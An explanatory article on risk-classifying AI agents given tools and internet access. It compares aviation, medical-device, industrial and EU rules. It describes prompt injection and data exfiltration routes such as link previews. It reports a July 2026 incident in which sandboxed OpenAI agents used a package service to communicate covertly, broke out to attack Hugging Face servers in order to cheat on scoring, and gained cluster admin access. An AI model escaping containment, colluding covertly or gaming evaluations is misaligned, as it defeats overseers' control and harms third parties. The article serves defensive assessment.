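# Classifying the risk of AI systems that gain tools and internet access

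## What risk classification is and why a new connection changes it

Risk classification means sorting systems into categories by how much harm they might do and how likely they are to do it. Regulators and engineers use it for aircraft, medical devices, power stations and, more recently, artificial intelligence, because they can't examine every system as closely as the most dangerous one. A classification applies to a system in a particular setup, so it may no longer hold once somebody connects the system to something new.

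Suppose a letting agency uses a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, to draft letters to tenants. The model runs on a machine with no internet connection. A member of staff pastes in some notes, then corrects the model's draft and posts it. The draft may be wrong or rude, but a person reads it before it is sent, and text from outsiders reaches the model only if staff paste it in. Then the agency gives the model a web browser and an email account so that it can look up the rules on deposits and answer tenants directly. The model itself hasn't changed, but now anyone who has the address can write to it, it can send a letter that nobody has read, and it can find information that it couldn't reach before. The agency may have judged the risk of the offline system correctly, but that judgement doesn't cover the system with a browser and email.

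### Risk and risk class

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Likelihood is how often one expects the harm to happen over a stated period or number of tasks, and severity is how bad it would be if it happened. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, and *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, both define risk in similar terms.

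Likelihood and severity are not much use alone. If the agency's assistant sends 1,000 emails a week and one in 5,000 goes to the wrong person, about ten emails a year will be misdirected. Ten misdirected reminders about bin collection are a nuisance, but ten emails containing somebody's bank details are a serious problem, even though the likelihood is the same. Assessors often have no such figure, especially for a connection that is a week old, and NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show that the risk is either high or low.

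A risk class is the category an assessor assigns to an AI system. It determines who must review the system, what they must test and which controls the operator must put in place. *Risk levels*, a guide to the AI Act from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that the higher the risk, the stricter the regulation. A spam filter faces few or no rules under the Act. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the provider of a high-risk system must, among other things, run a risk management system, keep logs and arrange for human oversight. Other published schemes differ in how many classes they have and where they draw the lines.

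A risk class is deliberately cruder than the risk behind it, so two systems with rather different risks can sit in the same class and get the same treatment. If the agency's assistant is put in too low a class, nobody tests what happens when a hostile email arrives. Too high a class also causes problems, because reviewers spend a month on a system that writes letters while a riskier one waits for review. NIST likewise warns that unrealistic expectations about removing risk can waste scarce resources.

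### How a model uses a tool

A language model by itself only produces text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced the first tools for ChatGPT, notes that this text can contain useful instructions but that another process has to follow them. That process is ordinary program code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness.

A tool is any function the model can call that reads from or acts on something outside it, such as web search, email or a database. The harness describes each tool in the model's input, along with the format for requesting it. When the model produces a request in that format, the harness applies any checks its programmers wrote and runs the request. It then adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces either another request or a final answer. A language model agent is a language model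 that runs in this kind of loop, choosing and carrying out actions through tools to reach a goal.

So the harness limits what the model can do. If it has no payment tool, the model can write a request for a payment, but nothing carries it out. The loop also puts whatever a tool returns into the same input as the user's instructions, and the model can't reliably tell text it should obey from text it should only read. This makes prompt injection possible. An outsider puts instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. Researchers have measured how often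 such attempts succeed, and those rates are relevant to estimating likelihood.

### What the connection changes

The letting agency's browser and email account had three effects at once, which are worth separating because each raises different questions.

Outsiders can now reach the system. Its attack surface (all the points where an outsider can get data or commands into it) used to be little more than what staff pasted in. Now it includes the inbox, the attachments, every page the browser opens and the tools' own software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that every component of an agent widens the attack surface, including its memory and data sources. They add that agents tend to gather sensitive material in one place, such as user requests, company documents and the keys to other services, which makes them attractive targets.

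The system can also act on the outside world, and here its permissions matter more than the model's capability. The six agencies describe an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of that access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like normal activity by a trusted agent. Harm can also occur without an attacker. In another example from the same guidance, an agent assigned to keep a server running switches off security updates because they require restarts. In a closed setting, that would have been a bad suggestion that someone could reject. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, make the general point that an agent's reasoning errors become wrong actions, which may have taken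 effect before anyone notices.

A new connection also expands the system's abilities, because it can fetch information and run programs. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tested WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that could search the web, on questions that invite common misconceptions. The best version answered truthfully 75% of the time, and both truthfully and informatively 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3, the model it was built from, but worse than people. Not all of this gain came from the browser, because the researchers had also trained the model on human demonstrations and ratings.

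In this case, the connection reduces the risk of false answers. It may also add a risk, since Nakano and colleagues worried that citations make answers look more authoritative and that users would rely on them too heavily. Either way, a test of the closed model no longer covers the connected one. The six agencies therefore recommend evaluating agents under changes in their tools and access, and give web search and code execution as examples.

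Much of the experience with connecting isolated systems comes from machines such as hospital drug pumps and aircraft. Once a drug pump is on a network, outsiders can reach it, and the results could be fatal. But its designers gave it a short list of commands (start, stop, change the rate), so an assessor can check what happens if each one arrives at the wrong moment. An aircraft also has a fixed list of commands, though a much longer one. Connecting such a machine makes it easier for the wrong person to give it a command, but usually doesn't give it new things to do.

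Tang and Saadé draw the same contrast with older software such as trading bots. An observer could mostly list a trading bot's permitted actions and ways of failing when its makers designed it. Nobody can do this in full for an agent. An email tool is a single command, but it can send any message to any recipient. Reading a tenant's file and sending an email may each be low-risk, but an agent that can do both can send the file to a stranger. The assessor of an agent therefore has to consider what the system can do, including what it has newly become able to do, as well as who can get in.

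The pump and the agent differ in degree. An attacker who replaces a pump's software is not limited to its list of commands, and Tang and Saadé note that some products called agents follow steps a programmer set in advance. An operator can also make an agent more like the pump by giving it fewer and narrower tools.

### From WebGPT to the agents of 2026

OpenAI did this with WebGPT in December 2021. The model could send a query to the Bing search engine, follow a link, find text on a page, quote it, scroll, go back, or finish, and the harness ignored anything else.

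Nakano and colleagues briefly discussed the risks of live web access. They wrote that if the model had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training would probably have reinforced this behavior if the model had happened to try it. They judged the actual risk very low because the model could only search and follow existing links, and its abilities seemed far below what it would need to get around that limit. They added that more capable models should require stronger evidence that web access is safe, even during training. Their reasoning was sound for that system, but it depended on the model being weak and having few tools, so it stops holding as either of those changes.

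ChatGPT plugins followed on 23 March 2023. They let the chatbot use services from outside companies, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier, as well as OpenAI's own browser and code interpreter. Before the launch, OpenAI had people attack the system, and they found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and get past safety restrictions. OpenAI then set limits for each tool. The browser could retrieve pages but not submit forms, which the company said reduced certain risks without eliminating them. On some badly built websites, for example, just opening an address deletes something. The interpreter could run programs, but they could not reach the internet. OpenAI called this the right "initial" tradeoff, which suggests it did not expect the limit to last. For the tool that searched a customer's own documents, which had no outside effects,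 OpenAI saw privacy as the main risk.

By 2026 agents were in general use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 998,481 tool calls sampled from customers' use of its models. Nearly half were for software engineering, with smaller shares for customer service, sales, finance and other work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The typical stretch was still about 45 seconds.

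When CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released the six-agency guidance on 1 May, it said organisations were increasingly building agents into "mission-critical environments" (CISA, 2026). The guidance itself, however, recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and advises against ever giving them broad or unrestricted access. To follow this advice, an organisation needs a way to tell which of its agents are low-risk.

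### Model, system and action

An assessor can assign a risk class to the model, the deployed system or a single action, and people sometimes confuse the three. The European Commission explains that the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when combined with further parts, such as a user interface. An agent typically contains a model and counts as a system. The distinction matters legally because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes, the Act and similar rules are intended to place different duties on model providers and system providers.

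Classifying the model means assessing what it could do, whoever uses it. The developer is usually best placed to make this assessment, which is useful but would be the same for the letting agency's offline drafter and its emailing assistant. NIST observes that organisations deploying a model may not recognise that their uses carry risks the developer did not foresee. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that how far an agent acts on its own can be a deliberate design decision and need not depend on how capable it is. For example, an operator can require a person to approve a very capable model's actions.

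The narrowest kind of classification rates a single action. Anthropic had its model Claude score each of those 998,481 tool calls for risk from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could do substantial harm. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and calls that sent meeting reminders averaged 1.7. About 0.8% of the actions (some 8,000 calls) appeared irreversible. Scores like these are useful for deciding which steps a person should approve. But Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. It also looked at each call in isolation, so the scores would miss the risk when one call reads a tenant's file and the next emails it to a stranger, if each looks harmless on its own.

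The deployed system is the model together with its harness, tools, credentials and data, and the people who approve its work. Adding a connection changes this system, which is the main thing to classify in the sections that follow. The model's rating is one input to that classification, and the ratings of single actions help in choosing controls. The letting agency has run two systems with the same model, and the second needs its own classification.

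## Listing what the system can reach

The first step in classifying a deployed system is to list everything it connects to, because an assessor can't rate the harm from a connection that isn't on the list. The list includes obvious tools, such as the browser, and connections people tend to forget, such as the service that supplies software updates or the program that displays the agent's answers.

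Suppose the letting agency has now also given its assistant read-only access to the tenant database and a place to run short programs that calculate rent arrears. With the browser and the email account, the list has four entries.

### What to record

For each entry, the assessor answers six questions:

- What can it read?
- What can it write or trigger?
- Whose credentials does it use?
- Can people the agency has no reason to trust write any of the content?
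- Does it offer an outbound path, meaning any way for information to leave the system?
- Can somebody undo its effects?

The agency's answers might look like this:

| Connection | Reads | Writes or triggers | Credentials | Untrusted content | Outbound path | Can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and browsing | Public pages | Nothing intended, but opening an address can set off an action on a badly built site | The agency's search account | Yes, from anyone who publishes a page | Yes, in search terms and addresses | No, once a request has gone out |
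| Code-running environment | Files placed in it, and whatever its network settings allow | Files, programs, and any service it can reach | Any keys stored in it | Yes, if it opens attachments or downloads software | Yes, unless something outside it blocks the network | Files yes, outside effects often not |
| Read-only database | Tenants' names, addresses and payments | Nothing | A database account that can only read | Some, such as repair requests tenants typed | Not by itself | Nothing to undo |
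| Email | Inbox and attachments | Sends and deletes messages | The agency's mailbox | Yes, from anyone who has the address | Yes | Not once sent |

On its own, the database is probably the safest of the four. Read-only access stops the agent from changing the records, but the agent can still pass them to the email tool.

The credentials column should record what an account allows, which is often more than the agent needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In another scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security updates to clean up the firewall logs as well. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider was not authorized to delete them. The agencies also warn against several agents sharing one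 key, so the assessor should note who else uses each account.

Some answers will be missing at first, and an assessor can treat each blank field as if it held the riskiest answer. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, uses the same rule. It lets a tool's supplier label the tool with four hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call, and whether it deals with the outside world. According to a March post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, a tool with no labels is given the riskiest answer on all four. The labels are reliable only if the supplier is, since a hostile supplier can mark a tool as read-only when it actually deletes the user's files.

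### Reading the entries together

The same post stresses that a tool's risk depends on which other tools the system has. It cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an outsider's instruction to fetch the private data and send it out. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar tool and a tool for running code. The letting agency's assistant has all three once it has access to both the database and the email account.

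NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* explains when an assessor can go beyond an inventory and trace every route from untrusted text to a sensitive action. If a program always calls the same tools in the same order, its designers can list the routes and keep untrusted text away from the sensitive steps. When the model chooses each step itself and can loop back, the number of routes typically grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it is safer to assume that text from any untrusted source can influence any tool. The inventory is still practical because the agent has a limited number of connections, even when there is no limit to what it might do with them.

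There is some disagreement about what should count as one entry. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a university there, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) prefer to analyse capabilities, such as running code or making payments, rather than individual tools. They point out that many search tools do much the same thing, while a single tool for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, can both read proposed changes and make new ones. Rules written for each tool would also soon be out of date.

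That is a good reason to set controls by capability, but an inventory that lists only capabilities leaves out too much. "Can send email" describes both an agent with its own mailbox and one that can send email as the managing director. It seems better to give each tool an entry and list under it every kind of action the tool allows, so that "GitHub" becomes at least two lines.

### Indirect reach

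An agent can often reach things that none of its tools mention by name. The code-running environment is the clearest case. If programs in it can open network connections, they can fetch pages, submit forms and upload files, so the agent still has internet access even if its browser is removed. The Model Context Protocol post similarly warns that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted access to a computer's command line leak data.

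Link previews are easier to miss. Many chat programs fetch any web address that appears in a message so they can show a title and picture. An outsider's instruction can get the model to write an address containing a tenant's phone number. When the chat program fetches the preview, the phone number goes to whoever runs that website, even though the model has only written text and nobody has clicked the link. NVIDIA lists a similar leak through tools that display Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that can include images from other sites. The program that displays the agent's output therefore needs its own entry in the list.

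A second agent adds its own tools to what the system can reach. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes in its summary of the six-agency guidance that each agent in a group has its own permissions, data sources and memory. If the letting agency's assistant passes repair requests to a contractor's scheduling agent, and that agent can post to a public calendar, then the assistant can in effect post there too. If the contractor refuses to say what its agent can reach, the assessor should record the agent as an outbound path and as a source of untrusted content. Some agents create helper agents while they work, and the inventory should state which tools and credentials those helpers receive.

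The US Food and Drug Administration likewise counts connections that a medical device's maker did not intend.

### Tools the agent finds while running

The Model Context Protocol weakens the assumption, made so far in the inventory, that somebody chose the tools and could list them. Under this protocol, tools are offered by a server, a program that often belongs to another company. The client, part of the agent's harness, requests a list of the server's tools, and the harness then offers them to the model as usual.

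The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time and to depend on the credentials the client presents, so a manager's account can produce a longer list than a trainee's. If the company behind a maintenance-booking server adds a tool for issuing refunds, the letting agency's assistant may be able to use it the next time the client fetches the list. The agency's inventory would then be wrong, even though the agency had released no new software and changed no settings.

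Some servers are designed to change which tools they offer. In *MCP*, a thread on the user forum for the Cursor code editor, a contributor describes servers that offer only a login tool until the user logs in, or that check the user's project before selecting which tools to offer. An assessor who lists the tools before logging in would record only the login tool.

The standard lets a server announce that its list has changed, but an assessor can't rely on these announcements. The Cursor thread is about a client that did not act on them. In the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on 28 July, clients receive the announcements only if they opt in, and may keep a stored copy of the list for a time that the server suggests. The issue is widespread, as programmers download the project's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

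An inventory entry for such a server should therefore include the date of the tool list, the credentials used to get it, and whether the harness passes new tools to the model automatically. The inventory stays accurate for longer if the harness offers the model only tools on a fixed list that the agency has approved. Even then, a supplier can change what an approved tool does without changing its name.

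### What OpenAI found in July 2026

An inventory records what people believe about a system. The belief that it has no path to outside networks, intended or not, deserves the most suspicion, because an assessor who accepts it will leave out most of the other risks.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and ran the models as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents had no direct internet access. They were also "meant to be fully isolated from one another", according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. However, the agents could install software from a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*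 (2026) explains that this service had its own internet connection, intended only for downloading packages.

METR found that about 1,200 of the agents used the package service to communicate, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. OpenAI says the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

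A good inventory could have caught part of this. Somebody might have listed the package service only as a way to install software. But the agents could also write to it, and OpenAI's technical report says that many of them shared one credential for it. METR's understanding is that nobody designed the service to stop its users from communicating with each other. The agents could leave messages there with only the permissions needed to install packages. To reach the internet, they needed security flaws, including some that nobody had known about, and no inventory would have listed those flaws. But it could have shown that the agents had access to a service connected to the internet.

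OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to agents using the package service as a message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. After the service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it had found, removed the shared credential from new work and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July problem did not understand the significance of the messages. The repairs closed the known routes, but OpenAI was wrong to treat the sandboxes as safe to use again.

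The two accounts aren't fully independent. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the records and could remove confidential material. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in its report. METR did not check OpenAI's report, so most of the explanation of why the barriers failed comes from OpenAI, which built them.

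The letting agency's assistant is unlikely to behave like this. The main model was an unreleased research model working on hacking tasks that were sometimes impossible. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when they ran with the harness and standing instructions of its public product. But The Decoder, citing METR, reports that agents at Anthropic have also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. An indirect path is also a problem for well-behaved agents, because an outsider who takes control of one through prompt injection can try to use the same path.

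### What evidence of isolation to ask for

When an operator describes a system as isolated, a reviewer should first ask for a list of every service the system can reach and everything those services can reach. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that blocking direct internet access "proved insufficient" when agents could get out through shared services, so a statement that the agent has no internet access is not enough. The list should also show which other systems use the same services and accounts.

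The reviewer also needs results from a tester who tried to break out of the system. The tester should start inside it, with the agent's own tools and credentials, and try to contact an outside address, leave a file where another agent can find it, and change the system's network settings. The record of each attempt should give the date, the configuration and what stopped it. A failed attempt is weak evidence that the system can contain the agent if the tester is less skilled than the agent. OpenAI is now developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments, which seems right for systems that run very capable models.

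Previously unknown flaws are harder to test for, so a reviewer should look for a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first. For high-risk work, OpenAI now requires one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set in the surrounding infrastructure. The useful evidence is a test in which the operator turned off the first barrier and the second still blocked access.

The tester's attempts should also have set off alarms. The reviewer can ask who received the alarms, how long those people took to respond and whether they had the authority to shut the system down. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

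All of this evidence goes out of date. OpenAI notes that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to create a gap. A reviewer should ask when the operator last ran the tests and what has changed since, and should expect the operator to rerun them after any repair.

The amount of checking should depend on the system. For the letting agency's original offline drafter, an assessor might need an hour to check whether the machine's wireless card is off, whether the machine shares a printer with the office network, and how it gets updates. If nobody can establish even these facts, the assessor should classify the machine as connected.

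## How regulators treat an isolated system that becomes connected

Other industries have years of experience with isolated machines that were later connected to a network. US aviation regulators write extra rules for the new connection, while US medical device regulators ask whether a device could connect at all. Factory engineers assess each link separately, and the European Union has begun to regulate most products with a data connection. None of these approaches fits a language model agent exactly, but they all deal with questions that anyone assessing agents will face.

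### A new network for the Boeing 757

In March 2025 the aircraft electronics maker Honeywell asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve a new digital network for the Boeing 757-200, an airliner that can carry up to 295 passengers. The network would open the aircraft's systems to airline networks, satellite services, the internet and the electronic flight bags that hold pilots' charts and manuals. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), which took effect on 1 June, describes the aircraft's networks, systems and databases as "previously isolated electronic assets".

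The FAA uses "isolated" loosely. Elsewhere in the document, it says these systems had "very limited connectivity" with outside networks. So a large increase in connectivity can call for new rules even if the system already had some. An agent that could reach only one weather service and then gets an open web browser is in a similar position.

The FAA requires anyone who modifies an approved aircraft to show that the modified version still meets the safety regulations that apply to it. In this case the agency decided that meeting those regulations would not be enough, because they were not written for aircraft with this kind of network. They don't cover access from outside to the aircraft's systems, and the new design made such access possible for systems needed for safe operation and maintenance. The FAA's list of dangers includes viruses, worms, user errors and deliberate sabotage.

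When the regulations don't cover a new feature, the FAA can write special conditions, which are extra rules for one particular design. They are supposed to keep the aircraft as safe as the existing regulations require. Honeywell must meet three:

- It must protect the aircraft's electronic systems from unauthorized outside access, including access that results from maintenance work.
- It must identify and assess the security threats, and put effective protection in place against any harm to safety, functionality or continued airworthiness (the aircraft's fitness to keep flying).
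- It must set up procedures that let the airline keep the aircraft airworthy, including after later modifications that might affect the protection.

The last condition matters because an airline may fly the aircraft for many years, and a mechanic who replaces a part could unknowingly undo the protection. The letting agency would need something similar, such as a note of which browser settings keep the assistant safe and who may change them.

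The conditions don't explain how to meet them. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a blog post, notes that the FAA typically puts the technical detail in a separate document. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the auditors who examine federal agencies for the US Congress, describes the certification process. The applicant proposes how to show compliance and gives the FAA a risk assessment. FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, and the applicant must reduce any risks to their satisfaction. The applicant then assembles a prototype with all its systems and tests whether the protections work. The FAA approves the test plans beforehand and reviews the results before deciding whether to certify the aircraft.

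If the protection depends on the airline's actions, the airline must also run a network security program for the aircraft. The program covers who can access the aircraft's networks and software, and how staff will detect, respond to and recover from an incident. The FAA monitors these programs as part of its ordinary safety oversight.

GAO found no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems that control and monitor an aircraft. That is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much the special conditions contributed, because nobody has published how often attackers have tried.

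### From special conditions to a general rule

The FAA first wrote cybersecurity conditions for the Boeing 787. According to the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), it has since written them for every new large aircraft design and every relevant design change. It issued 68 sets between 2013 and 2022. Each set took an average of about 170 staff hours and cost the agency $13,498. In 2026 the FAA issued the Honeywell conditions without first asking for public comments, because it had already published their substance several times and received no substantive comments.

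In August 2024 the FAA proposed to replace most of these one-off conditions with a general rule, section 25.1319 of its regulations for large aircraft. Applicants would have to identify and assess the risks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", reduce them as far as necessary, and write instructions for maintaining the protection. The FAA would expect them to consider how severe an attack's effects could be and how likely someone is to exploit each weakness. They would also have to examine each system separately and in relation to the others, because a threat can spread from one system to another.

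The FAA expected to save only about $92,000 a year itself. Applicants would presumably save money too, but the agency lacked the data to estimate how much. It was more concerned that writing rules for one project at a time could lead to standards that differed between aircraft, and between the United States and other countries.

The proposed rule covers only effects on the safety of the aircraft. The FAA gives the example of a device that processes passengers' credit cards. The rule would apply to this device only if it could also affect systems that matter for safety, and other laws would have to deal with the theft of card numbers. This limit suits an agency responsible for aircraft safety, but an assessor who copied it for the letting agency would ignore a leak of tenants' bank details, which may be the most serious harm the assistant could cause.

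The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted general rules before the FAA. Its staff took part in the FAA advisory group that recommended a general rule in 2016. EASA proposed its rules in 2019 and finalised them on 1 July 2020. EASA's rules also cover small aeroplanes and helicopters, for which the FAA considers its existing rules sufficient.

The FAA doesn't appear to have issued its final rule. Chemical Facility Security News reported on 1 June 2026 that the agency had not yet sent one to the White House budget office for approval, and GAO still described it as a proposal on 16 July. In July, the general equipment rules for large aircraft still ended at section 25.1317 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The FAA's web page *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, last updated on 15 September, doesn't list the rule either, though the page may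 be incomplete. Until the FAA finishes the rule, it will probably keep writing conditions for each project.

### Medical devices that could connect

Under US law, a medical device can count as connected even if its maker never meant it to go online. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023, defines a "cyber device" by three tests:

- It includes software that the company seeking approval has validated, installed or authorized.
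- It has the ability to connect to the internet.
- It has technological characteristics, also validated, installed or authorized by that company, that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the second test very broadly. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance it issued on 3 February, counts any ability to connect, intentional or not. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, and USB, ethernet and serial ports all qualify, even if a technician only plugs in a cable for a few minutes during servicing. The FDA reasons that if people can connect a device to the internet, somebody may do so whatever the manufacturer intended. It cites WannaCry, malicious software that locked up hospital computers and medical devices around the world.

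The guidance isn't legally binding, but section 524B is. The FAA seems to have had a similar concern about physical connectors. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) reports that in February the agency required locking features on network interfaces in certain Bombardier aircraft, to keep unauthorized people off the network.

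The FDA's reading has a practical advantage, because a reviewer can more easily check for a port than judge a manufacturer's intentions. It also covers many devices that rarely or never go online, so the FDA adjusts the amount of work it asks for to the risk. A simple thermometer with no connection may need only a few security controls. The FDA expects more substantial design work if the same thermometer is connected to a network or other devices, or is part of a safety-critical control loop.

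When discussing how often manufacturers should release routine security updates, the FDA compares a connected thermometer with a connected surgical robot. An attacker who takes over a thermometer that only measures and reports temperature is likely to do less direct harm to the patient than one who takes over the robot. But the FDA adds that the attacker could use the thermometer to reach other devices nearby, and the harm could then be much greater. In July 2026, OpenAI's package service, a tool for installing software, similarly became a route to the internet.

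The FDA decides whether a device needs a cybersecurity review based on whether it can connect, and how thorough the review should be based on the possible harm. An assessor could treat agents the same way. Any outbound path or source of untrusted content would require a review, even if the agent ended up in a low risk class.

A manufacturer seeking approval for a cyber device must submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after the device goes on sale, along with a list of the device's software components. It must also show that it has processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. The FDA interprets "related systems" to include the manufacturer's update servers and connections to hospital networks. Since manufacturers can't foresee every hospital's setup, the FDA advises them to design for the least secure network they expect.

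The FDA also applies these requirements to changes that need a new submission. The changes it lists as possibly affecting cybersecurity and requiring a submission include new connectivity features and changes to encryption, authentication or how the device receives software updates. A separate FDA procedure helps manufacturers decide which software changes need a submission. If a change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as a new sterilization method, the manufacturer can submit less information but must still report any critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks.

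The FDA treats cybersecurity risk separately from the risk that software will malfunction. A device with a high software risk can have a small cybersecurity risk because of its design, and the reverse is also possible. This suggests giving an agent two ratings, one for how easily an outsider could misuse it and one for how much harm its ordinary mistakes could do. The letting agency's offline drafter, for example, was hard to attack but could still get a tenant's rent wrong.

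### Dividing a factory into zones

A large factory or water treatment plant may contain thousands of connected devices, so asking whether the whole site is connected isn't very helpful. Engineers often use IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems from the International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. The FDA accepts that one part of the series, on secure product development, may also suit makers of medical devices.

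Under IEC 62443, the plant's owner first decides which equipment the assessment covers and makes an initial estimate of the worst harm an attack could cause. The owner then divides the equipment into zones, which are groups of devices with the same security needs. The links between zones are called conduits. Office computers belong in a different zone from the machines that control the plant, and safety equipment also needs separation. The standard recommends separate zones for wireless devices and for temporarily connected equipment, such as a maintenance laptop.

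The owner compares the initial risk with what the company will tolerate. If the risk is too high, the owner examines the zones and conduits in more detail to work out who might attack, which weaknesses they could use, how likely they are to succeed and what would happen if they did. The owner has to approve the results, which determine how much protection each zone and conduit needs.

Suppose a manager at a water works wants to see live flow readings from the pumps on an office computer. The pumps and the office are in different zones, so the new link is a conduit. The engineers ask whether commands could travel back along it to the pumps. If so, they could install a device that physically lets data pass only from the pumps to the office. The manager would still get the readings, and an attacker who took over the office computer couldn't use that link to stop a pump.

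The standard expresses the protection needed as one of four security levels. They describe the kind of attacker that the zone or conduit should withstand:

| Security level | What the protection should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means, with moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and moderate motivation |
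| 4 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means, with extensive resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and high motivation |

The owner sets a target level, checks which level the available products can support, and later measures which level the finished system achieves. The level can differ between kinds of protection. For example, a pump controller may need strong protection against unauthorized commands but little secrecy about the pump's speed.

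A security level ranks attackers by their means, so it is not a risk class. The owner considers the possible harm when choosing a target level, but two zones with the same level may have very different consequences if the protection fails. An assessor who used these levels for agents would need a separate measure of severity.

The zones are useful for thinking about agents. The letting agency's inbox and browser are in a zone where strangers can write whatever they like, and its tenant database should be in a more protected one. The assistant can use both, which effectively makes it a conduit between them. The engineers at the water works can restrict their conduit to flow readings in a fixed format, but the agency can't restrict the free text its assistant reads in that way. The agency therefore has to assess the assistant itself as a link, along with the network connections on either side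 of it.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a general product security law adopted in 2024, uses a data connection as the main test for whether it applies. It covers hardware and software on the EU market if their intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. This includes a baby monitor, a word processor and a factory sensor that reaches the internet only through another machine. Medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment are mostly outside the Act because they have their own rules.

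The FDA asks whether a device can connect, while the EU asks whether people will foreseeably connect it. A forgotten USB port would therefore count under the FDA's reading, but it might not under the Act if nobody could reasonably be expected to use it. In practice the two tests will often give the same answer, because people tend to use available ports.

Manufacturers have to assess a product's cybersecurity risks, limit its attack surface, ship it with secure default settings and fix weaknesses during a support period. They can check their own compliance for most products, but may need an outside assessor for the more sensitive products the Act lists, such as firewalls. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027, so there is little evidence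 yet of how well the Act works.

The Act also applies to some changes after a product goes on sale. A modification is "substantial" if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. A company that substantially modifies another company's product and then sells it takes on the manufacturer's duties. A software firm that added web access to another firm's offline drafting program and sold the result would probably take on these duties.

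However, the Act applies to products that companies supply to others. If the letting agency were in the EU and its staff built the assistant purely for their own use, the assistant would generally fall outside the Act and need no cybersecurity assessment under it, even if it had the same tools and data as a commercial product. The agency would still have duties under other laws, such as those on personal data.

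### Triggers, decisions and evidence

The four approaches differ in what starts a review and who makes the decision:

| Approach | What triggers review | Who decides | What the responsible party must show |
|---|---|---|---|
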